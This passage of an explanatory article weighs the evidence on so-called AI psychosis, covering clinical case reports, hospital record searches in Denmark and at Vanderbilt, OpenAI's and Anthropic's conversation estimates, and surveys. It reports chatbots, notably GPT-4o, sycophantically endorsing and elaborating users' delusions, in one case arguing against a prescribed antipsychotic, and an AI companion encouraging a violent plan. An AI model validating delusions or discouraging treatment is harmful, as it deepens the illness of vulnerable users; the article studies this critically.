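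The case from Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire is weaker evidence. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a 41-year-old man who called the police from a hotel because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his work with AI. He had been writing about what he called quantum research and had used AI tools to generate symbols, one of which reminded him of a symbol from his childhood. He had previously become psychotic after using cannabis and anabolic steroids, and hospital tests this time confirmed cannabis use and suggested steroid use. His father said he was barely sleeping because he worked such long hours with AI.

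Caldwell and Ho think AI probably worsened the man's symptoms by making him lose sleep. They quote no reply in which an AI tool endorsed his beliefs, so the case shows that AI was the subject of his delusion but not that a chatbot helped build it. He declined admission, did not meet the state's standard for involuntary treatment and went home the next day. Whether he recovered is unknown.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who became psychotic about a year after she began confiding in a chatbot. She had no psychiatric history, and medical tests ruled out intoxication and neurological disease. She was unhappy in her marriage, had a two-year-old who was often ill, and was under pressure to return to a demanding job. She used the chatbot occasionally at first, and eventually for several hours a day, often late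 at night. Its answers seemed so close to what she wished her husband would say that she decided he was secretly writing them. Later she believed that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Her symptoms faded over several weeks with an antipsychotic, proper sleep, psychotherapy and less time with the chatbot.

Of these patients, she has the fewest competing explanations, and she used the chatbot for months before anyone noticed delusions. But chronic lack of sleep and severe stress could also explain her psychosis. Treuer and Incze also raise the possibility that the psychosis came first, and that its early stages may have led her to withdraw from her husband and turn to a chatbot before anyone could see that she was ill. They do not report that the chatbot ever agreed that her husband was behind it. If their account is right, the chatbot's merely attentive replies gave her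 the material for a delusion it had never endorsed.

### How the six patients compare

| Patient | Earlier mental illness | Main rival explanation | Did the authors read the chat log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. A, 26 | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Lost sleep, stimulant | Yes |
| London man, 30s | None | Psilocybin and other drugs, lost sleep | Yes |
| Man treated with paliperidone, 19 | Social anxiety | Psychosis came before heavy chatbot use | Not reported |
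| Girl, 13 | Anxiety, depressive symptoms | Bipolar disorder, insomnia, caffeine | Unclear; her parents found it |
| Dartmouth man, 41 | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Cannabis, steroids, lost sleep | Not reported |
| Software developer, 30 | None | Chronic sleep loss, stress | Not reported |

Five of the six patients had never been psychotic before, but only two had no earlier psychiatric problem of any kind, and one of those two had just taken a large amount of psilocybin with several other drugs. Four had a strong alternative explanation for the episode, and in the 19-year-old the illness seems to have come first. Neither applies to the software developer, but her doctors do not report seeing what the chatbot wrote to her. Five of the six were badly short of sleep. As with Ms. A, the chatbot may have kept them awake, or they may have turned to it because they could not sleep.

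All five patients with a known outcome improved, but their doctors changed medication, sleep and chatbot use at about the same time, so the recoveries provide little evidence about the role of chatbot use.

In another case, a 60-year-old man became paranoid and began to hallucinate after he consulted ChatGPT and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. His blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, according to PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice*, and his symptoms subsided after he stopped taking the bromide. The bromide almost certainly caused his psychosis, but the chatbot's role is less certain because his doctors never saw the conversation. Ms. A's doctors have her conversation, but no blood test can measure its effect on her.

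### From single cases to a count

Ms. A's logs and the London transcript are enough, without a comparison group, to establish that GPT-4o encouraged and elaborated on delusional ideas in people who were becoming or already were acutely ill. They also establish that on at least one occasion it argued against a prescribed antipsychotic. These cases give doctors a reason to ask such patients about chatbots.

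Case reports can't show how often this happens, because they don't count the people to whom it didn't happen. Doctors write up the patients who surprise them, and journal editors like novelty. The reports on four of these six patients include a claim to be the first, or among the first, of some kind. A patient whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor would be less likely to be written up.

Adding the published reports together can give a misleading count of cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 cases, but fewer than ten of the entries in its list are reports on particular patients or users. The others include commentaries, literature reviews, a 2005 experiment on how people relate to computer characters and a study of 36,070 therapy app users that found signs of benefit. One of the patients is a 56-year-old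 man with persecutory delusions whose case ended in a killing and a suicide. He is very probably Stein-Erik Soelberg, whom the *Journal* had already written about, so adding the medical cases to the press cases would count him twice.

The list includes some patients not discussed above, such as a 30-year-old autistic man hospitalized three times for mania with psychotic features. Sahin, Çobanoğlu Osmanlı and Kılınç (2026), in *Case Report*, describe another, a 17-year-old in Turkey with psychotic depression who attempted suicide after using a chatbot. More case reports will make the pattern harder to dismiss, but they will not show how common it is. To estimate that, researchers have to search the records of all patients in a health system for those whose doctors noted chatbot use, as Bergson and colleagues did at Vanderbilt.

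## Searches of hospital records

A record search begins with every patient in a health system, including the great majority who had no unusual experience. Researchers search clinicians' notes for words such as "ChatGPT", then read the matching notes and decide which describe harm. They find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, the clinician wrote it down and the search terms matched the clinician's wording.

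The Danish search that Schechner and Jargon cited was the first of its kind on this subject, as far as its authors know. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, draws on the records of the public psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 1, 2022, and June 12, 2025, those services had contact with 53,974 patients, and staff wrote 10,712,856 notes, almost 200 per patient. Researchers had earlier used the same method to look for effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on psychiatric patients.

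The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". They had asked ChatGPT to list likely misspellings. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, or one note in about 59,000. The search could not distinguish a patient who asked ChatGPT for a recipe from one who believed it was sending secret messages, so two team members independently read all 181 notes and discussed any disagreements. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients.

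The word "potentially" matters because the readers were instructed to include a patient if chatbot use might be contributing to symptoms, and the examples included a chatbot that was only the object of a delusion. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia who came to believe that ChatGPT was spying on them could therefore count, even if they would otherwise have had the same delusion about something else, such as the television.

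### What the 38 Danish patients had

Only 11 of the 38 cases concerned delusions. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The other 16 fell into seven categories, including mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety, each with fewer than five patients. The researchers withheld the exact numbers to protect patients' identities. Even if every patient with mania was also psychotic, the delusion and mania categories would include at most 15 patients with psychosis.

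The 38 Danish cases include people who used a chatbot to restrict calories, look up suicide methods or seek constant reassurance. Those may be serious harms, but they are different problems from psychosis, so quoting 38 as the number of psychosis cases overstates it. Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, describes the harm as "primarily" worsened delusions. That is misleading, because worsened delusions are the largest category but make up only 29 percent of the cases.

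The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. These numbers don't establish whether chatbots help more patients than they harm, because clinicians have little reason to record everyday uses such as help with a letter. The researchers caution that companies have generally not developed or tested these products as therapy.

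Of the 53,974 patients, 126 (one in 428) had a note that mentioned a chatbot. Many more must have used one by the middle of 2025, so the notes leave out nearly all ordinary use. Staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only "AI" or a product such as Character.AI. The low count does not show how many harmful cases were missed, because clinicians are more likely to record a chatbot that features in a delusion than one used for everyday tasks.

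Danish privacy law prevents the team from sharing the records, and the team could not describe individual cases. Readers have to trust two researchers' reading of clinicians' summaries of what the 11 Danish patients with delusions said. Ms. A's case report lets readers see what ChatGPT wrote to her, so they have a basis for disagreeing with her doctors.

### Four roles for a chatbot

A count of cases can fail to distinguish delusions about a chatbot from delusions that a chatbot encouraged. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a way to separate them in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, a 2026 article in The Lancet Digital Health. Flathers is a software engineer, Roux has lived with schizophrenia, and Torous is the Boston psychiatrist who expected a surge of patients that did not happen. The abstract, on the website of the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Torous's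 hospital, distinguishes four roles for chatbots and mentions four real cases.

A chatbot acts as a catalyst when it sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. The abstract's likely example is a father who asked a chatbot about the number pi, talked with it for more than 300 hours and came to believe in mathematical formulas that could alter reality. A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it worsens existing symptoms. In one such case, a chatbot endorsed the distorted beliefs of an Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis.

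A chatbot is a co-author when it helps the user develop a story that leads to dangerous action. In 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT's release, a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that court records show the teenager's AI companion had supported his claim to be an assassin and encouraged him to act on the idea. A chatbot is the object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself, for example that it is conscious or divine. The abstract's remaining case, which probably belongs in this category, is a Florida man whose grief at losing access to a ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police.

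The roles matter for treatment because they affect whether taking the chatbot away would help. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who begins to think a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. But if a patient with a well-controlled illness starts staying up all night for a simulated romance, ending the conversations might prevent a relapse.

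A chatbot can have several roles in one patient's illness. Ms. A's chatbot was arguably a catalyst or an amplifier during her first episode, and during her relapse, when she thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone, it was also the object of her delusion. The catalyst role is the hardest to establish, because a doctor has to judge that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Torous calls this role very hard to prove.

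### The Vanderbilt search

Bergson and colleagues applied the four roles to patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They searched records from December 1, 2022, to April 15, 2026, for terms including "AI", a broader list than the Danish team's, and kept only patients diagnosed with psychosis. This left 187 visits by 73 patients, out of more than 578,000 visits by 215,712 people, according to Лищук's article on the Russian science news site N + 1, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (2026).

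In the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups. They rated 28 patients as having "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used a chatbot for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but no clinician had documented chatbot use.

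The 28 patients in the last group had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. They were as numerous as the patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. A patient can believe that an AI controls the hospital without ever having used ChatGPT. Some of the 28 may have used a chatbot without telling anybody, in which case the raters would have put them in the wrong group.

The notes recorded chatbot use by 45 patients with psychosis, and the raters thought it had harmed 28 of them, or 62 percent. This percentage cannot be applied to everyone with psychosis who uses chatbots, because psychiatrists usually don't record harmless use, such as planning a holiday with ChatGPT.

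### Why so many were in a first episode

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI. If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one with neutral users about six times in 1,000, and the one with the AI-delusion group about three times in 100.

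The groups are small, though. If three more of the neutral users had been in a first episode, the difference between them and the patients with AI-associated psychosis would no longer have been statistically significant. Those patients were also younger. A first episode usually comes in early adulthood, and young people are probably more likely to confide in a chatbot, so age could account for part of the pattern.

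Another possible explanation, which Lee (2026) suggests in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog article on the study, is that doctors record more chatbot use during a first episode because they interview the patient for longer. But longer interviews should also turn up more neutral use, and only three first-episode patients had neutral use recorded. The explanation could still hold if doctors write down chatbot use mainly when it sounds strange. A doctor who has known a patient with schizophrenia for ten years may not ask what led to the latest version of a familiar delusion.

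Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people in that state are "hungry for answers", so they may turn to a chatbot to make sense of what is happening to them. This is plausible, and it would explain why people who have lived with the illness for years seem less affected. But it also means the illness can lead to the chatbot use. Sheffield thinks chatbots could then make the psychosis worse, which may be true, but the notes can't show how these patients would have fared without one.

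The patients with AI-associated psychosis did not differ significantly from the others in earlier psychiatric hospital stays, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts. People in a first episode might be expected to have had fewer hospital stays, but some had perhaps been in hospital for depression or another condition. The groups were also so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

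### How rare is the catalyst role?

The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three. Лищук lists the chatbot as a co-author in the remaining case, while Lee lists that case as unclassified. The three catalyst cases make up 11 percent of the sample, but a sample of 28 is compatible with a true share of about 2 to 28 percent. Those three patients were about one in 72,000 of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt.

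The raters classed the chatbot as a catalyst in only three cases, although 17 of the 28 patients were in a first episode of psychosis. Because only 11 patients were not in a first episode, at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases must have been people who had never been psychotic before. The raters evidently thought a chatbot could amplify faint early symptoms or another mental illness.

That choice is reasonable and fits the example of the Australian woman, but it is broader than the definition Torous gave the Harvard Gazette, which requires a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Under his definition, at least seven of the Vanderbilt patients could not be amplifier cases. Some might count as catalyst cases instead, which would make that role, the rarest, considerably more common.

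The raters worked from notes, and a first episode often follows months of faint symptoms, such as suspicion, that nobody wrote down. If no doctor later asked about those symptoms, a chatbot that amplified them may look like a catalyst. The Vanderbilt team also used a rating system that no one has validated clinically. Their finding that chatbots seldom make healthy people psychotic agrees with what Sakata and Torous believe, but it is weaker support than it appears from the percentages.

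The object role may also be more common than six in 28. Of the 102 people with delusions in the reports Morrin and colleagues studied, 47 believed that an AI was conscious, and many of those beliefs would qualify as delusions about the chatbot. The Vanderbilt raters gave each patient only one role, so they could have counted a patient who worshipped a chatbot that also praised his theories under "amplifier". The two groups also differ, since Morrin's came through an online support group for people who say chatbots harmed them.

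### Did GPT-4o make the difference?

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. The researchers point out this timing. One way to test whether it is meaningful is to estimate how many cases would have fallen in that period anyway.

The study covered 1,231 days, of which 702, or 57 percent, came after the release. At a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in the later period, and the probability of 24 or more falling there by chance is about one in 800. So the rate of recorded cases almost certainly rose, from just under three a year to between 12 and 13, about 4.5 times the earlier rate.

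But chatbot use also grew over those years, and so did clinicians' awareness of it. If three times as many patients were having long conversations with chatbots, and clinicians were 1.5 times as likely to write it down, that would produce a 4.5-fold rise even if chatbots' behavior hadn't changed. Vanderbilt's clinicians began the study because they had noticed such patients, so at least some of them were paying attention. In Denmark, mentions of chatbots in the notes also increased over time, and Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of the increase in harmful cases probably came from staff knowing more about the technology.

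It is also uncertain how many of the 24 patients were using GPT-4o. The search term "ChatGPT" matched only 15 of the 28, so some of the others may have used a different company's product. More than a third of the later period came after August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model.

Comparing the harmful cases with the 17 neutral users would be more informative than looking at timing alone. If records of neutral use rose just as steeply after May 2024, wider use and greater awareness would be enough to explain the rise in harmful cases. A much steeper rise in harmful cases would suggest a change in the chatbots, although newspaper stories about "AI psychosis" could have made doctors especially alert to harm. The comparison would be rough, because there were only four cases before GPT-4o's release. The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o made things worse.

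### Turning the counts into rates

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in the records | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| All potentially harmful cases | 38, or one in 1,420 | Not counted |
| Delusions (Denmark) or AI-associated psychosis (Vanderbilt) | 11, or one in 4,900 | 28, or one in 7,700 |
| The same, per 100,000 patients | 20 | 13 |
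| Range compatible with chance variation, per 100,000 | 10 to 36 | 9 to 19 |

The Danish rate looks about 50 percent higher, but the ranges overlap, so chance could explain the whole difference. Comparing the 38 Danish patients with the 28 at Vanderbilt would be even less appropriate. That comparison makes the Danish rate look more than five times as high, mostly because the Danish count includes eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and other problems that the Vanderbilt team left out.

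Differences in method make even the closer comparison unreliable. The Danish team searched for two words and their misspellings, while the Vanderbilt team also searched for "AI", which should find more cases. But the Danish readers counted cases where chatbot use had potentially contributed to symptoms, while the Vanderbilt raters had to decide that it had made the psychosis worse. The Danish records come from specialist psychiatric services, which may treat more people with severe illness than all mental health care at an American medical center. The Vanderbilt study also ended ten months later, when many more people were using chatbots. Some of these differences would raise the Danish rate and others would lower it, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

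The rates in the table are shares of all patients, including those who never used a chatbot. Neither figure is an incidence, which is the number of new cases that arise in a defined group of people at risk over a given time. Calculating the incidence of AI-associated psychosis would require knowing how many people used chatbots and for how long. The Danish team published only counts and warned against inferring an incidence rate from them. The rates also can't be applied to the public, because most people who are well, or who become ill but never seek care, don't appear in these records.

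How rare the cases seem depends on which patients are counted. Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to one in 7,700 patients overall. If one in 20 of those patients had a psychotic disorder, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same 28 cases would be one in 385 patients with psychosis. Both rates would be correct, but the second would be more useful to a psychiatrist who treats schizophrenia.

### The tip of the iceberg

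Østergaard believes his team found only "the tip of the iceberg" and that many more cases have gone undetected. *The Parallel Consultation* describes how patients often use chatbots without telling their clinicians. Even when patients do tell them, researchers can't find the disclosure if the clinician doesn't write it down. According to Lee, Iris Sommer, a Dutch psychiatrist who was not involved in the Vanderbilt study, thought its number of cases was surprisingly small and urged caution with the term "AI psychosis."

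Cases could be rare even if most went unrecorded. If Vanderbilt's clinicians recorded only one case in ten, the true number would be 280 instead of 28, which is still only one mental health patient in 770. For the true figure to reach one in 100, the clinicians would have had to record only about one case in 77. Missing that many seems unlikely when psychosis is severe enough to bring someone to hospital, where staff try to find out what happened, but less unlikely when a patient attends a clinic twice a year and keeps the chatbot secret.

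A clinician who has read about "AI psychosis" may also blame a chatbot that the patient merely happened to be using, and a rater has little besides the clinician's account to go on. Missed cases are probably the bigger problem, since neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. But no one has measured either error, so any estimate of the true number of cases is a guess. The preprint's description of AI-associated psychosis as an "infrequent but real phenomenon" is fair if "real" means that clinicians see such patients, but chatbots have not been shown to be responsible.

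Østergaard accepts that his study does not prove causation, but he argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and that governments should regulate them. His evidence supports advising patients better than it supports regulation. A doctor can reasonably ask someone with a history of grandiose delusions to be careful with a chatbot because of 11 worrying cases, since the advice is a small burden and the possible harm is serious. Regulation affects every chatbot user, including people like the 32 who seemed to benefit, and would need evidence about much more than delusions in one Danish region.

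Hamilton Morrin, the King's College London psychiatrist whom the *Journal* quoted, has planned a third search, in Britain. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes the project, which uses anonymized records to find out how often clinicians mention chatbots, which patients are most likely to use them, and what they use them for. Morrin's team will also read the records of some patients with psychosis for signs that a chatbot helped bring on their symptoms or made them worse. No results appear to have been published by December 2026.

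The British study could add most by examining who uses chatbots as well as who seems to come to harm. If the team reviews psychosis records whether or not they contain a word such as "ChatGPT", it may find cases a keyword search would miss, such as a patient whose doctor wrote only that he "talks to his computer all night". The study would still depend on what doctors thought to ask. A hospital could compare psychotic and non-psychotic patients directly if it asked every new patient the same questions about chatbot use and recorded all the answers.

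## OpenAI's usage figures and other attempts to count cases

Hospital records leave out people who never see a clinician, but a chatbot company can search its users' conversations directly. The *Journal*'s figure of 560,000 ChatGPT users a week comes from such a search. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.07 percent of weekly users show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania." OpenAI gave only the percentage. Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, pointed out that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Multiplying the two gives 560,000, a number the Australian Psychological Society also published.

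### What OpenAI counted

The company looked for signs in conversations and did not diagnose anyone. Mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy with little need for sleep, can occur without loss of contact with reality. OpenAI did not say how many users showed signs of mania alone. Its guide for identifying such conversations also covers milder signals, such as isolated delusions, and it is unclear whether those count toward the 0.07 percent. The estimate also does not measure what the chatbot did. A man with long-standing schizophrenia who asks ChatGPT how to stop his neighbors from reading his mind could count even if it tells him to call his doctor.

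A weekly share isn't enough to calculate a yearly total. The total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week.

OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. It called its analysis an initial one and said that the estimates might change materially and that later figures might not be comparable. There is probably no earlier figure to compare them with either. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not psychological distress. The 0.07 percent figure therefore can't show whether such signs became more common after GPT-4o came out.

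### False alarms

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that a detector has to flag some harmless conversations to catch a useful share of the worrying ones. It might flag a novelist drafting a paranoid character or a woman describing her brother's illness. When a condition is very rare, almost everyone screened doesn't have it, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms relative to real cases.

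False alarms can inflate a count of rare cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.02 percent of users are truly affected, and that the detector catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 160 of the 200 who are affected and about 500 of the other 999,800. The total would be about 660, or 0.07 percent of users, and about three quarters of those flagged would be false alarms.

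For the same number of affected users, the total flagged would fall to 260, including 100 false alarms, if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of unaffected users. At 0.1 percent, the total would rise to 1,160, including 1,000 false alarms.

Working backward from the total is no easier, because very different assumptions can produce the same total. The numbers in this table are also invented, and every row comes out at about 0.07 percent.

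| Users truly affected | Share of them the detector catches | Share of other users it wrongly flags | All users flagged | False alarms among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 80% | 0.07% | 0.071% | 99% |
| 0.02% | 80% | 0.05% | 0.066% | 76% |
| 0.075% | 80% | 0.01% | 0.070% | 14% |
| 0.15% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.070% | 14% |

Among 800 million users, the first row would mean 8,000 affected people and the last row 1.2 million. So 560,000 could be far too high, or less than half the true number. OpenAI did not publish either error rate with its estimate or say whether it had already corrected for false alarms. If it had, the problem would be smaller.

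Clinicians could measure the false alarms fairly easily by reviewing a random sample of flagged users. Missed cases are much harder to measure. In the first example, the detector misses 40 people among more than 999,000 unflagged users, so clinicians would have to check about 25,000 of those users to find one.

### Users who would be psychotic anyway

Even a perfect detector would find many people whose psychosis has nothing to do with chatbots. Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor (2018), in *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues*, reviewed 73 studies from around the world. The median prevalence was 3.89 per 1,000 people at a given time and 4.03 per 1,000 over 12 months. If ChatGPT's users resembled the people in those studies, about 3.1 million of the 800 million would have a psychotic disorder at any given time, more than five times the *Journal*'s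 figure.

This gives some support to the Slashdot reader who suspected that OpenAI's figure was no higher than the ordinary rate of psychosis. But chatbots could still have made thousands of people ill without the 0.07 percent figure looking any different. Many people with a psychotic disorder have few symptoms in a given week, particularly if they take medication, and others never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT. The review also has no category for mania, which OpenAI counted.

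New cases matter more here than existing ones, because the *Journal*'s psychiatrists were worried about people becoming ill. In the Canadian province of Ontario, the rate of new psychotic disorders in 2023 was 99.7 per 100,000 people, according to HealthDay. At that rate, about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop a psychotic disorder each year, or roughly 15,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Ontario is not typical of the world, but a rate a tenth as high would still give 1,500 people a week.

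### Anthropic's count of conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a percentage similar to OpenAI's, but it measures something different. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. It found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076 percent of them, meaning that Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or provided fabricated information. In 0.048 percent, it found signs that the user's view of reality had actually become distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief.

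Anthropic classified severe cases by Claude's responses rather than the user's mental health, so its figure would not include a psychotic user whom Claude steered toward a doctor but could include a healthy user to whom Claude gave invented facts. OpenAI's figure could include the first user but not the second. Anthropic also counted conversations instead of people, so someone who started ten qualifying conversations would count ten times.

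The ratings also contain errors. More than 95 percent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still reach that figure. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the figures too low. Sharma and colleagues think the 0.048 percent is probably an underestimate also because people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot.

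The researchers also looked for trends in conversations on which users had sent feedback. Between late 2024 and late 2025, more of these conversations had the potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions, particularly after May 2025. They are unsure why, though different kinds of people may have started sending feedback. The trend also covers much more than delusions.

Bergson and colleagues write that their rate at Vanderbilt, 0.013 percent, "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages. The similarity is a coincidence, and the figures do not confirm each other, because the Vanderbilt rate is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of all ChatGPT users or all their messages.

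### Reports from volunteers and friends

The Human Line Project, the support group whose accounts Morrin's team analyzed, has collected almost 300 cases, but these are reports from people who came forward, not confirmed diagnoses. Morrin and colleagues began with 237 responses to the group's online form, sent between August 2025 and February 2026. They removed 52 that were duplicates, empty or too short on detail, and found clear delusions in 102 of the remaining 185. Those 102 were 43 percent of the original responses. Membership is an even worse measure of the number of cases, because members include relatives and friends. The group had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026).

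The form may also have shaped the answers. The version for relatives and friends had a direct question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, and it had checkboxes for "psychosis" and "delusions". The direct question may be one reason belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme.

Only 86 accounts included a date for when the harm began, mostly between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI admitted an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations the same month. But the form opened in August, and people are probably more likely to report recent harm.

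Like a hotline for suspected drug side effects, such a collection can reveal an unexpected problem quickly, but it can't provide a rate.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried in 2025 to get around this by asking people who had no special reason to report a case. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he surveyed 4,156 readers without telling them the subject in advance. He asked whether they, a relative, a co-worker or one of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. They reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such contacts, for a total of 623,400 people, or about one case per 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

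The figure of 150 contacts per reader is a guess. If readers knew only 50 people well enough to notice, the rate would be one in 2,700. Alexander tested the method by also asking how many of these contacts were identical twins or were named Michael, and the results were close to the known rates (0.3 percent against 0.4 for twins, 1.2 against 1.3 for Michaels). This makes the assumption more believable, but a friend may hide a delusion, so readers are less likely to know about it than about a friend's name.

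Alexander could classify 60 of the cases from readers' descriptions. Of these people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories, and 16 had only become rather eccentric. The other six had no known risk factor and seemed fully psychotic. From those six, he estimated a stricter rate of one in 100,000 a year.

The strict rate is probably too narrow for judging whether chatbots cause harm, because it excludes the vulnerable people whom Sakata and other psychiatrists worry about most. Adding the 19 people with risk factors but no earlier psychosis would give about one in 20,000. Even the six are uncertain, since a reader may not know about a friend's drug use or family history. Alexander presents his result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, made because nothing better was available, and it is useful as one.

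### Young adults at risk

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) asked whether people with early signs of psychosis use chatbots differently. In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 952 whose answers they kept, 846 had used generative AI. A 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were put 241 of those users at elevated risk of psychosis and 605 at low risk. The questionnaire is a screening test, and most people who score high on it are not psychotic.

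| | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| Agrees that AI can reveal they are special, unique or powerful | 28% | 9% |
| Agrees that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them | 17% | 3% |

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI. They were also not significantly more likely to spend over 30 minutes on a typical session, although long conversations are central to the cases in the *Journal*. Only 95 people in the survey reported sessions that long, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

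The answers about delusion-like experiences are hard to interpret. Someone who already believes others are plotting against them will probably say yes to questions about plots whether or not the questions mention AI. Some statements are also not very strange. One is that AI interacts with the user "in a special way because of who I am," which is more or less true of a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Another is that AI systems use people's data to influence world events, and 11 percent of the low-risk group agreed.

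Buck and Maheux asked everything at one time, so their survey can't resolve Sarma's chicken-and-egg problem.

### Has psychosis become more common since 2022?

If chatbots were making large numbers of people psychotic, health services should eventually see more new cases. The rate of new diagnoses in Ontario did rise, but it was already climbing from 62.5 per 100,000 in 1997, long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 1997 and 2023 it rose by about 60 percent among people aged 14 to 20 and was stable or falling among those aged 21 to 50, according to Pharmacy Times' *Psychiatric Disorders Have Increased in More Recent Birth Cohorts, Study Suggests* (2026). The cause is unknown, but the researcher Daniel Myran calls drug use a leading possibility in Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026).

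Rates can also rise quickly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In England, referrals for a suspected first episode of psychosis were 29 percent higher in April 2021 than before the pandemic, according to Rethink Mental Illness' *Symptoms of psychosis significantly increased during pandemic* (2021). A similar rise in 2025 would have looked like strong evidence that ChatGPT was causing psychosis.

These figures cover diagnoses and referrals, not hospital admissions, and the Ontario data end in 2023, before most of the reported chatbot cases, so they don't show whether admissions have risen since 2022. A small effect would be hard to detect anyway. One extra case per 20,000 people, the rate from Alexander's broader group, would add five to Ontario's roughly 100 new cases per 100,000, about as much as the existing trend adds every three years.

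A very large effect would be easier to see. If ChatGPT had just caused psychosis in all 560,000 users OpenAI counted in a single week, that would be 70 new cases per 100,000 users, enough to raise a rate like Ontario's by 70 percent. Clinicians would probably notice such an increase, and John Torous did not see one. It is therefore unlikely that all 560,000 users were new cases caused by ChatGPT, though an increase of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

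Measuring the true incidence would take a study that starts with people who are not psychotic, records how much they use chatbots and follows them for at least a year. Clinicians would have to interview anyone who seemed to become ill, without knowing how much that person had used a chatbot. The study would also need a comparison group of similar people who use chatbots little or not at all.

If 100 in 100,000 light users became psychotic in a year, and heavy use raised that rate by half, the study would need about 78,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few research teams could recruit that many. Linking chatbot companies' usage records to diagnoses held by health services, with users' consent, is probably the most realistic way to do it.

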